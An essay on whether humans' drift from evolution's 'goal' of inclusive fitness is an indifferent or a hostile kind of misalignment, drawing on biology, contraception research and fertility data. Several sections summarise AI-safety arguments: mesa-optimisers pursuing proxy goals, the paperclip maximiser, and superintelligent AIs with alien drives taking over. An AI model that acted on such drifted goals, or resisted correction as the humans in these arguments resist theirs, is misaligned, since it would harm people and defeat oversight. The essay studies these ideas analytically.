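# Human drift from inclusive fitness as a case of indifferent rather than hostile misalignment

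## What it means to say that humans drifted from evolution's goal

Human drift from inclusive fitness is the gap between what natural selection favoured in human ancestors, roughly the spread of their genes, and what their descendants pursue. People use contraception, have small families and put much effort into pleasures that produce no children. Writers on artificial intelligence took an interest in this gap because AI developers also adjust a system repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, and they cannot be sure that the system will pursue what the measure rewards. Some of these writers take the human case as a warning. Others point out that people mostly ignored evolution's "goal" and never turned against it. The two camps largely agree about the biology.

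### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection follows from reproduction, inheritance and mutation. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), a chapter that helped to found evolutionary psychology, describes it as a feedback process. Organisms make copies of themselves, with occasional random errors. Most errors that affect an organism's ability to reproduce harm it. A few improve it, and the improved design leaves more copies than competing designs until it replaces them. Over many generations, these improvements can build up into an organ as complex as the eye, with its lens, iris and light-sensitive retina, without any foresight. Chance can also spread a useless change through a whole population, but chance alone would not produce an eye.

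"Improve" here means to increase inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and through its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Relatives count because they are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene, so a gene can spread when its bearer helps them breed. Khan, in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, recounts how William Hamilton set out to explain altruism formally as a graduate student in 1960s England. Hamilton (1964) introduced the term "inclusive fitness" in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*.

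Biologists call the condition under which help evolves Hamilton's rule:

*rb* − *c* > 0

*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) defines *c* as the fitness cost to the helper, *b* as the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* as the genetic relatedness between the two. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Khan reports that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane quipped that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. If his own life counts as a cost of 1, he would exactly break even, because two brothers at 1/2 each give a weighted benefit of 1, as do eight cousins at 1/8 each. Selection would favour a gene for such a sacrifice only if he saved a third brother or a ninth cousin.

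*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (2014) tests Hamilton's rule on a small bird whose adults sometimes help to rear other birds' broods. The helpers' relatedness to the brood was 0.16. Helping lowered a helper's survival rate by 0.23, which the researchers convert into a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents". The benefits were extra chicks that lived to join the population and a slight gain in survival for the male whose nest it was. Multiplying out the study's figures and weighting them by relatedness gives a benefit of about 0.048. This is larger than the loss, so helping increases the transmission of the helper's genes overall, even though it lowers the helper's own chance of survival.

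Biologists still disagree about what the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) points out that the rule, in its most general form, applies to every case of natural selection, including cases where *r* is zero. A statement that abstract may not explain much about social behaviour in particular. The comparison with AI needs only the looser claim that selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness. In a common shorthand, inclusive fitness is then the *source objective* of human beings, meaning what the process that shaped them was selecting for. This is only shorthand, and some critics doubt that a mindless process has an objective at all. Hamilton himself wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness.

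### Why selection built drives and not a wish to spread genes

An organism can be very good at leaving descendants without wanting any. Tooby and Cosmides described individual organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers, a phrase that AI writers later adopted. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction. Selection acted on these mechanisms over past generations, and they now produce the organism's behaviour. Selection cannot tailor that behaviour to one individual in one situation.

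Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks people maximise their fitness would ask how the salt increases Susan's. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, gives people a taste for salt, and how it related to the body's need for salt and the chances of finding some in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which much of human evolution took place. Susan can salt her eggs because she likes the taste, without her brain representing fitness, consciously or otherwise.

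Some evolved mechanisms do work by pursuing goals, but these goals are immediate, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) think it is probably impossible to build "maximize your fitness" into any computational system as a goal, though they acknowledge that some biologists hold somewhat contrary views. They trace the idea that organisms pursue fitness partly to a habit of speech. Physicists can safely say that a muon "wants" to decay as long as everyone remembers that this is a metaphor. Talking about the goal of evolution is riskier because animals really do have goals, so people can easily move from "evolution maximises fitness" to "organisms try to maximise fitness", which does not follow.

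An adaptation can also misfire. Selection shaped today's mechanisms under past conditions, so organisms behave adaptively now only to the extent that current conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that matter to the mechanism. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is by definition a claim about the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses taste buds to make the same point in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He writes that they fit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operate in one of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

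A *proxy goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake that used to go along with the source objective. Sweetness and sex are both examples. *Coupling* is how far satisfying a proxy still advances the source objective, and it can weaken while the desire stays the same. For example, the craving for sugar did not have to change for chocolate to satisfy it without improving fitness.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that selection did not produce a direct desire for descendants, which would seem safer for the genes, because acting on it would take more computation. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out for itself that eating, cooperating and avoiding pain serve that end. In the paper's extreme example, a child would have no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it realised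 that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Selection has already favoured drives that lead to these behaviours, so the brain can work on how to get food without first working out why food matters.

Early humans also could not infer from anything they saw or felt that DNA existed, let alone how their actions affected its spread. For them to want to spread their genes, the genome would therefore have had to specify an inborn model of genes and of everything that bears on fitness. Hunger and pain are far easier to specify because they are tied to things the senses already register.

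### How the comparison entered writing on AI

AI researchers got the term "optimization daemons" from discussions of humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues proposed replacing it because they thought it made the machinery sound too much like a person. In their vocabulary, a *base optimiser* is a process that searches for a system that performs well, such as the training algorithm that adjusts a neural network. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans for those that score well by its own standard. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". Its standard may differ from the base optimiser's, because the training algorithm selects the network for its outputs and not for the goal behind them.

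In their toy case, a program learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door. Every door in training is red, so a program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things earn identical scores, and more practice in the same mazes won't separate them. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program may still navigate perfectly well, but to a red object instead of the door.

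Hubinger and colleagues use evolution in the paper as an illustration from another field. Evolution is the base optimiser, human brains are the mesa-optimisers, and a decision not to have children is an example of behaviour that scores poorly on the original objective. Plants are not mesa-optimisers, because they follow ready-made rules and do not search for anything. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen.

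*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022; also published on MIRI's website) relies much more heavily on the comparison with evolution. It treats humans as the one known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks it reckless to ignore how that case went. Selection optimised ancestral humans for a single simple thing, inclusive fitness, yet they did not come to pursue it explicitly. He adds that the break with fitness came when contraception and much other new technology arrived in one burst, far too fast for selection to respond. It did not come immediately with farming, which people took up some 40,000 years into what he describes as a 50,000-year ascent.

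The same essay gives a reason to expect this kind of drift to happen again. The process that shapes a creature corrects its false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions and so to bad results. It doesn't correct a "wrong" goal as long as that goal produces good results in the conditions of training. So abilities carry over to new circumstances better than goals do. Humans walked on the Moon with minds that selection had shaped for other tasks, but by then their goals no longer tracked fitness very well.

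Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, continued the comparison in forum posts. He distinguished the modest claim that people do not maximise fitness from the much stronger claim that an AI which cared about human values only in the way that people care about fitness would make a future of little worth. He and Yudkowsky then presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement argues that most people do not care about genetic fitness at all "in the deep sense", but care about friendship, love, family and children, which are proxies for it. It adds that if AIs came to care about kindness in the way that people care about fitness, they would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction.

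### Loyal, indifferent or opposed

In this literature, *misalignment* is any difference between what an agent pursues and the source objective, or what its makers intended, whatever the agent's attitude toward that objective. A *loyal* agent pursues the source objective as an end. An *indifferent* agent gives the objective's success or failure no weight as an end. An *opposed*, or hostile, agent wants the objective to fail as an end, not merely because failure would help it get something else. An agent can be indifferent or opposed to another being's welfare in the same sense.

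Behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone is loyal to fitness, indifferent to it or opposed to it. A woman who raises six children because she loves children does what a loyal agent might do, but she may have no interest in her genes. A man who stays childless because he would rather travel is indifferent to fitness, and one who stays childless because he wants his genes to die out is opposed to it, but the two would look the same in a census. A better test is what people would do if they could raise or lower their fitness without giving up anything else they want. A loyal agent would raise it, an opposed agent would lower it, and an indifferent agent would have no reason to do either. People also differ in this respect, so claims about "humans" here describe most people, not all. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that a handful may care deeply about propagating their genes.

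An agent's motives determine less about the outcome than one might think. Plants give off oxygen as a waste product of feeding themselves, "not for the pleasure of watching humans breathe", as Tooby and Cosmides put it, yet humans breathe it. Harm can also come about without ill will. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It hates nobody, but human bodies consist of atoms that could become paperclips, as MIRI's version of Yudkowsky's essay explains, so every person it leaves alive means fewer paperclips.

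Damage of this kind is *incidental harm*, which an agent causes as a side effect or as a means, without wanting it for its own sake. Calling an agent *benign* means only that its motive is not hostile, and it can still do great harm.

### The benign reading as an argument

The hopeful use of the human case rests on the claim that people are indifferent to fitness and not opposed to it. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

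1. Natural selection is an imperfect optimiser. It favours organisms according to their inclusive fitness, but it does not reliably give them fitness as a goal.
2. It produced agents, human beings, who pursue proxy goals instead.
3. Where the proxies and fitness came apart, people neglected fitness. They did not attack it.
4. AI training is an imperfect optimiser in the same sense, so the agents it produces will probably stand to their training objective much as people stand to fitness.
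5. So imperfect training will mostly yield agents that are not hostile.

Pessimists agree with most of this. Yudkowsky's essay centres on the claim that selection optimised for fitness and produced creatures who want other things. He and Soares also describe people as neglecting their genes rather than attacking them. They argue more strongly than the optimists do that training resembles selection. They could even accept the conclusion, because their case does not depend on the machine being hostile.

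The book's argument does not mention hatred at any step, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The argument is that current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training, that these AIs will most want a world humans would find basically valueless, and that superintelligent ones will be in a position to take over and create it. Carlsmith disputes this argument and holds that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely.

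People disagree about how reassuring it is that a misalignment is indifferent rather than hostile. Optimists see indifference as a mild fault. People still have children, and many badly want them, so perhaps AIs would likewise keep some concern for humans. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects this hope. It argues that the proxies humans evolved to pursue separated from reproduction only recently and will probably drift further, since people have so far accepted every technology that gave them more of what they liked, whether or not it helped them pass on their genes. On this view, a lack of hostility does not protect humans once an indifferent AI has enough power.

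A second crux is whether an agent's attitude toward an objective predicts its attitude toward people. In premise 3, people neglect an objective, but the hostility at issue in the conclusion would be toward people, who have interests and can suffer. The argument needs a reason to link the two attitudes, and its five steps do not include one.

Less pessimistic writers do not all accept the resemblance in premise 4 either. Carlsmith observes that selection could not have directed human motives toward inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until quite recently, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty early in training.

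Carlsmith also makes a point about humans that does not involve evolution. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it submits to correction, for instance by letting its operators shut it down or alter its values. Some also use the word for any powerful AI that is safe despite having imperfect values, and he uses humans to show that these are different properties. Humans do not perfectly share one another's values, and they generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the human equivalents of being shut down or having their values modified. Yet they "aren't at least presently aiming at omnicide", the killing of everyone.

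The comparison is with how people treat one another, so it already concerns beings with interests. But the word "presently" limits the claim. Carlsmith grants that an agent that optimised extremely hard for long-term goals that were not exactly right would create a world of roughly no value to humans. His hope depends on building a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue even when it has the chance.

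## Contraception

Contraception is a standard example of human drift from fitness because people developed it to have sex without pregnancy. Writers on AI treat it as a clear case of intelligent creatures keeping a drive but discarding the result that made selection favour it. Whether it fits that description depends on what made people have children before effective contraception existed.

### From late marriage to the pill

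Couples limited births long before they had reliable devices. They married late, abstained from sex for a time after a birth, withdrew before ejaculation, or avoided sex on days when they thought conception was likely. Late marriage alone could greatly reduce births. Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, notes that women in Sweden married at about 27 on average in 1875. Sweden's birth rate that year was similar to that of Egypt or Peru when he wrote, although half of Egyptian women had married by 18.5 and half of Peruvian women by about 21.

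The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, according to Focus 2030's *The access to contraception around the world*. Like intra-uterine devices, implants and injections, it prevents pregnancy far more dependably than withdrawal or counting days. The economists De Silva and Tenreyro describe how fear of a population explosion soon led governments into what was in effect a global population-control programme, which supplied contraceptives and tried to change people's ideas of a proper family size. At a 1994 conference in Cairo, 179 states agreed that population policy must respect the right of couples and individuals to decide how many children to have and when.

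UN DESA (2025), the United Nations department for economic and social affairs, estimates that 871 million people used modern contraceptive methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Among women aged 15 to 49 who want to avoid pregnancy, nearly 78 per cent now use a modern method, compared with about 70 per cent in 1994. In sub-Saharan Africa the share rose from 29 to 57 per cent. More than 250 million women worldwide want to avoid pregnancy but do not use a modern method. Global Issues' *Around 224 million women still don't access family planning* (2025) cites a later figure of nearly 224 million women, mainly in developing regions, from the UN's reproductive health agency. The two agencies may be counting different groups, so the number may not have fallen.

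### Two readings of the same invention

On the standard reading, natural selection gave people a sex drive, which produced children because sex led to pregnancy. Soares adds that when people became able to work out that sex spreads genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to have sex for that reason. On this account, people had never cared about spreading their genes, and contraception revealed this.

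Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI alignment, objects that a drive for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn needs years of care and will die if neglected. He therefore distinguishes three things people want for their own sake: sex, children, and looking after children, including other people's. Selection also gave people many desires unrelated to children, and people have always weighed all of these desires against one another.

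Sotala's evidence comes from societies without modern contraceptives. Anthropologists report that the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women often buried babies born before a settled union, fieldworkers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them until well into their teens, so they prefer small families. Farmers, who can put children to work, have more of them. In his view, contraception is a new way to make the same trade-off.

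*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post, similarly observes that many people today who have condoms stop using them because they want children. Some go through in vitro fertilisation, which involves a good deal of discomfort and none of the pleasure of sex. A drive for sex alone would not explain either choice.

The infanticide evidence shows that parents have long limited their families, but not that doing so reduced their fitness. A forager who abandons a baby she cannot carry may save the two-year-old she is already carrying, so her choice may increase her fitness. A couple with a secure income who stop at one child are probably not saving another child's life. They may be weighing the same desires as the forager, but with a very different effect on fitness.

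Sotala accepts that old desires can have new consequences in new conditions. He thinks many versions of the argument also imply that modern people behave in ways completely divorced from what selection favoured, and he rejects that stronger claim. Defenders of the standard reading reply that their argument doesn't depend on it, because the old drives can yield fewer and fewer children without anyone acquiring a new one.

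The readings imply different effects of contraceptives on births, which demographers can measure. If children were mainly a by-product of sex, handing out contraceptives should make births collapse, whatever family size people say they want. If people also want children for their own sake, births should stay close to the number they want, and contraceptives should mostly help them hit that number and choose the timing.

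### The Matlab programme

The best-known field test began in October 1977 in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. The International Centre for Diarrhoeal Disease Research, Bangladesh, divided 149 villages into two areas of roughly equal population. In one area, trained village women visited every married woman of childbearing age about once a fortnight, offering pills, condoms, injections and intra-uterine devices. The other area had only the ordinary government service. From 1982 the programme also phased in health care for mothers and children. PRB's *Family Planning and Family Well-Being* mentions that this included immunisation. By 1989 the comparison area was receiving similar services.

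The researchers did not assign villages at random. They kept each area in one block so that contraceptives and advice would not spill over from one to the other. The areas may therefore have differed in ways nobody measured, though censuses from before and soon after the start show that they were similar in most respects.

Within 18 months, the programme had raised contraceptive use in its area from 7 to 33 per cent. By 1980, the total fertility rate was 5.1 there and 6.7 in the comparison area. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. It can exaggerate the change in family size because it falls when women postpone births as well as when they forgo them.

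*Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by following 1,820 women until 2012, when nearly all had finished having children. It compared women by where they had lived before the programme began. The table gives the average number of children per woman, and the differences are adjusted for characteristics such as education and religion.

| Women born | Births, comparison area | Births, programme area | Adjusted difference | Surviving children, comparison area | Surviving children, programme area | Adjusted difference |
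|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 7.20 | 6.66 | −0.52 | 5.41 | 5.24 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| 1950–1961 | 5.72 | 4.95 | −0.67 | 4.73 | 4.22 | −0.40 |
| 1962–1973 | 4.30 | 3.51 | −0.50 | 3.71 | 3.15 | −0.36 |

Contraceptives therefore did reduce births, by about half a child per woman or slightly more. This counts against any version of Sotala's view on which supply makes no difference. But women in the middle group, who were between 16 and 27 when home delivery of free contraceptives began, still had about five children each. Within the comparison area, the youngest women had 2.9 fewer births than the oldest, a much bigger difference than the one between the two areas. Some of that decline may be due to services that reached the comparison area later, so it can't all be attributed to women wanting fewer children.

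### How fewer births can leave more children

The programme reduced births more than it reduced the number of surviving children. In the middle group, women had 0.67 fewer births but only 0.40 fewer living children. Barham and colleagues attribute the difference to the child health services that reached the programme area first. Longer gaps between births may also have contributed. The average gap lengthened by 0.30 years in the middle group and by 0.81 years in the youngest.

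Children born very close together are more likely to die. A new pregnancy can cut short the breastfeeding of the previous baby and gives the mother less time to recover, and the two infants then compete for her milk and attention. A woman can therefore end up with more surviving children by giving birth fewer times. For example, if she had eight children two years apart and lost four, she would have four left. If she instead had six children three years apart, over about the same period, and lost one, she would have five.

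Spacing births increases the number of surviving children only if survival improves by a larger proportion than births fall. In Matlab the improvement was too small, with about 83 per cent of the children born to the middle group surviving in the comparison area and about 85 per cent in the programme area. With 0.67 fewer births, women in the programme area would have needed a survival rate of about 94 per cent to end up with as many living children. Where child mortality is higher, or births come closer together, a woman who used contraception could leave more descendants than one who did not.

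### Do people have the number of children they want?

Pritchett, an economist then at the World Bank, compared developing countries using household surveys that had asked women how many children they wanted. He found that differences in desired fertility between countries accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in actual fertility. Actual fertility also rose almost one for one with desired fertility, so if women in one country wanted two more children on average than women in another, they had about two more. He concluded that the demand for children drives fertility and that access to contraceptives matters little.

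Mothers may be reluctant to call a living child unwanted, in which case stated desires would follow actual births. Pritchett tried to avoid this problem by using a question about the future. He took the share of women with two, four or six children who wanted no more, and used only the part of stated desires that these answers predicted. The relationship between desired and actual fertility hardly changed. In 17 countries with surveys at two dates, he found that fertility had fallen by 1.08 births on average, while desired fertility had fallen by 1.32. If better access to contraception had been driving the decline, women should have been having fewer unwanted births, but the gap between actual and desired fertility had grown in 11 of the countries.

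The two measures that gave the strongest results start from actual births and remove the unwanted ones, so they were bound to resemble actual births to some degree. A third measure, the average number of children that women called ideal, does not have this problem, and it accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. Pritchett attributes the lower figure mainly to measurement error, but the result is still a reason to treat 90 per cent as the upper end.

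He explained Matlab's success by arguing that the programme made contraception "much cheaper than free". Workers saved women the cost, the journey and the search for information, and their visits helped to overcome disapproval from husbands and neighbours. He estimated that a woman of 35 would have received more than 300 visits, and that the core service cost 35 times what Asian governments typically spent per married woman on comparable work. Even so, women who wanted no more children accounted for only 12.4 per cent of the extra contraceptive use, while women who wanted to space their births accounted for 57 per cent. Later figures from Barham and colleagues show that families in the programme area stayed smaller than those in the comparison area, which would not have happened if the women spacing their births had merely postponed them.

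Other researchers accepted part of Pritchett's case. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic conditions are very important causes of fertility decline, but disputed his claim that family planning programmes have a "quantitatively small" effect. The Guttmacher Institute cites the demographer John Bongaarts, who found in surveys from 18 countries that how far women use contraception to act on their preferences varies with the level of fertility. A later review by Miller and Babiarz, counting only studies that found a significant effect, estimated that programmes explain between 4 and 20 per cent of fertility decline. *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, published by the advocacy group C-Fam, describes how the economists Günther and Harttgen re-tested Pritchett's result. They largely confirmed it but found women in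 sub-Saharan Africa less able than others to have the number of children they wanted.

De Silva and Tenreyro's history raises a deeper problem for Pritchett's division between desire and supply. Programmes that promoted the small family as a norm may have changed how many children women wanted, and his method would attribute that change to the women's own wishes. The origin of those wishes matters less for the dispute about evolution, because people who have as many children as they want, whatever influenced them, are not having them merely as a by-product of sex.

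The standard reading still holds for sex. In a 1987 survey of Mexican women, those with secondary education reported having sex about 40 per cent more often than those with no schooling, though they had fewer than half as many children. In Taiwan, couples had sex more often during years in which fertility fell steeply. Older ways of keeping families small, such as late marriage and long abstinence, had required people to give up sex. Modern contraception separated sex from births, so people no longer had to, and the number of births came to depend more on another proxy goal, the desire for children.

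### What a user of contraception opposes

A couple using contraception want to avoid a pregnancy now. They may be short of money or space, worried about the woman's health, or busy with a baby. The child would carry their genes, but that plays no part in their decision. They would have the same reasons if children inherited nothing from their parents.

Birth spacing shows the difference between indifference and hostility to fitness. A woman who uses contraception to wait three years before her next child may leave more or fewer surviving children as a result, depending on local mortality. Her motive is the same either way. If she wanted her genes to fail, she would need to know which effect to expect, and she would stop waiting if it improved her children's chances of survival too much. She would also have reason to regret the birth of a niece, who shares a quarter of her genes by descent.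 An agent loyal to her genes would care about the same facts but want the opposite result. Most people who use contraception make no such calculation, so they are indifferent to fitness in the sense used here, though they often care a great deal about children.

Contraception has also harmed people, though not because its users had turned against their genes. Pritchett, looking back on the debate, says that programmes driven by population targets violated women's rights in China and India. The officials responsible wanted fewer births, and some overrode the women's wishes. Individual users, by contrast, often avoid the harm caused by older methods such as infanticide, because preventing conception leaves no child to be killed.

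A few people do use contraception for a reason that involves genes. A couple who both carry a gene for a severe childhood disease may decide not to conceive because they know what it could do to their child. They oppose the spread of that gene, at least in their own family, for the child's sake. If doctors could prevent the disease, many such couples would be glad to have a child who carried the gene.

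## Falling fertility

Birth rates in most of Europe and North America began to fall decades before anyone could buy the pill. Contraceptives make it easier to have a small family, but they do not explain why people want one. The timing is also odd from an evolutionary point of view, because people began to have fewer children at about the time they could afford to raise more.

### The demographic transition

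Demographers call a population's move from high death and birth rates to low ones the "demographic transition". At the start, women have many children, many of the children die, and the population grows slowly if at all. Death rates then fall as water becomes cleaner and doctors learn to prevent disease. Birth rates stay high for a time, so the population grows fast. A couple with six children just replaces itself if four of them die before adulthood, but if only one dies, the next generation is two and a half times as large. Eventually birth rates fall as well, and growth slows. In many countries, birth rates have since fallen so low that each generation is smaller than the one before.

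Births began to decline in France at the start of the nineteenth century. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of the rest of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), the decline in many African countries began only about three decades before they wrote.

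Fertility did not always fall steadily. In the United States, it declined from about 1880 to the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s, and fell below replacement level by the mid-1970s.

### Current rates

Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population would hold steady in the long run without migration. Women bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so they need 2.05 births on average to have one daughter each, and slightly more because some girls die before they can have children. Where mortality is low, replacement level is about 2.1.

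World fertility is now close to replacement level. *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the United Nations' flagship population report as of September 2026, gives a world rate of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and projects 2.23 for 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this projection is too high because it misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they calculate a rate of at most 2.19 for 2026. They put worldwide replacement at about 2.20, since mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that measurement error could explain the small gap between these two figures.

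The national figures are clearer. About 68 per cent of people live in countries or areas with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, according to UN data in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026). South Korea has the lowest rate among the 20 largest economies, at 0.76, according to UN projections for 2026 in MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026). The other rates below come from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, except Singapore's, which comes from IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

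| Country | Year | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2026 (projection) | 0.76 |
| Singapore | 2025 | 0.87 |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 |
| Tunisia | 2024 | 1.45 |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 |

Postponed births may exaggerate the decline, but very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Wealth and subsidies have not prevented it in Singapore. The fertility rate there was 1.24 births per woman a decade ago, and the government has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year.

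### A lineage at one child per woman

A simple calculation shows what such rates mean for fitness. Suppose a woman has one child, who has one child, and so on, always with unrelated partners. Ten generations later she still has a living descendant, but each generation has halved the share of her genes that the descendant carries. More generally, if every descendant has *n* children, she has *n*<sup>*g*</sup> descendants in generation *g*, and each carries on average (1/2)<sup>*g*</sup> of her genes. Her total genetic contribution to that generation is therefore:

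*n*<sup>*g*</sup> × (1/2)<sup>*g*</sup> = (*n*/2)<sup>*g*</sup>

A value of 1 means that copies of her genes are as numerous as they were in her own body.

| Children per descendant | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 57.7 |

The same arithmetic applies to a head count. If a community of 1,024 people, half of them women, marries only within itself and has one child per woman on average, the next generation has 512 people, the fifth has 32, and the tenth has one. Dividing by 2.1 instead of 2, to allow for the surplus of boys and for early deaths, leaves about 25 people after five generations and fewer than one after ten. Ten generations take three centuries at 30 years each. At South Korea's rate, the community would have six people after five generations.

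These calculations hold fertility constant, but *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* argues that selection will raise it again. An average of one also includes some people with three children and others with none, so many lines would end early while a few did well.

Selection also depends on relative numbers. If everyone had exactly one child, the population would shrink, but no gene would become rarer relative to others. Women worldwide still average more than two children, so a lineage averaging one child per woman shrinks both in absolute numbers and as a share of the population.

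### Could a small family leave more descendants?

Having more children does not always leave more descendants, for example when births are too close together. Mace observes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, time and money, and every additional child leaves less for the others. Biologists call this the quantity-quality trade-off. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, define "quality" narrowly as an offspring's ability to survive and reproduce, insofar as this depends on parental investment. Selection should favour the combination of number and investment that yields the most descendants in the long run. Many birds come close to this combination by adjusting the number of eggs they lay to the conditions.

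*When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of the same trade-off in humans, drawn from church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. So a modern couple who stop at two might be doing what selection favours without knowing it. Their children would inherit more and get a better education, and might then have more surviving children of their own.

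This argument requires two children to have at least twice as many children each as four would have had; otherwise, the smaller family has fewer grandchildren. Its defenders can argue that the benefit comes later, after the family has kept its wealth for several generations, but having fewer children must eventually produce more descendants.

### What happened to the descendants

*Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) made the problem prominent among evolutionary researchers. If people use favourable circumstances to spread their genes, those with the most wealth and success should have the most children. Vining reviewed data from modern urban societies and found the reverse. The expected pattern appeared only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility. These were the people sociobiologists most often cited in support of their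 theory.

Later data make the inverse relationship look less general than Vining thought. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* shows how pooling different groups can mislead. Among Mongolian women past childbearing age, reproductive success was lowest in the cities, but within every region it rose with wealth. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, which found that those with higher scores on military ability tests had more children.

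A positive link between wealth and births would not show that small families increase fitness, because rich people can have slightly more children than poor people while both have far fewer than would maximise their descendants. Researchers have to count grandchildren to find out whether small families increase fitness.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues used data from Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether low fertility is a good long-term reproductive strategy. Interviewers spoke to 7,107 men between July 1990 and July 1993, and to 1,325 of them at greater length. If the strategy worked, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. The researchers found no such advantage, though children from smaller families got more education and earned more. Kaplan and colleagues call the sample representative, while later researchers have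 described it as opportunistic. It also left out women, and men can't report children they don't know about.

Swedish records allowed a longer and more reliable test. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They knew how many children each person's parents had and the occupation of the head of the household. They traced the descendants through parish and state registers to the end of 2009.

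Growing up in a small family brought clear social advantages. People from families of one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. Their family income was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. These comparisons adjust for, among other things, the household's occupation, which had larger effects than family size. The benefit was greatest in households that already had high status. Much of the advantage also reached the next two generations, though it weakened. Family size accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among people born in 1915–1929, but only 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

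The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40 than those of large families, and they did not have more children. To estimate fitness, Goodman and colleagues took each living descendant's expected number of future children, multiplied it by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member, and added up the results. On this measure, people from families of seven or more scored slightly higher than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 of a standard deviation.

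Cohort members' own fitness correlated with their number of children at 0.84. Some correlation was inevitable, since a person with no children has no descendants to count. The nearly straight-line relationship is more telling, because the line would have levelled off or turned down if children from large families had gone on to leave fewer descendants. The cohort averaged 1.7 children each, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

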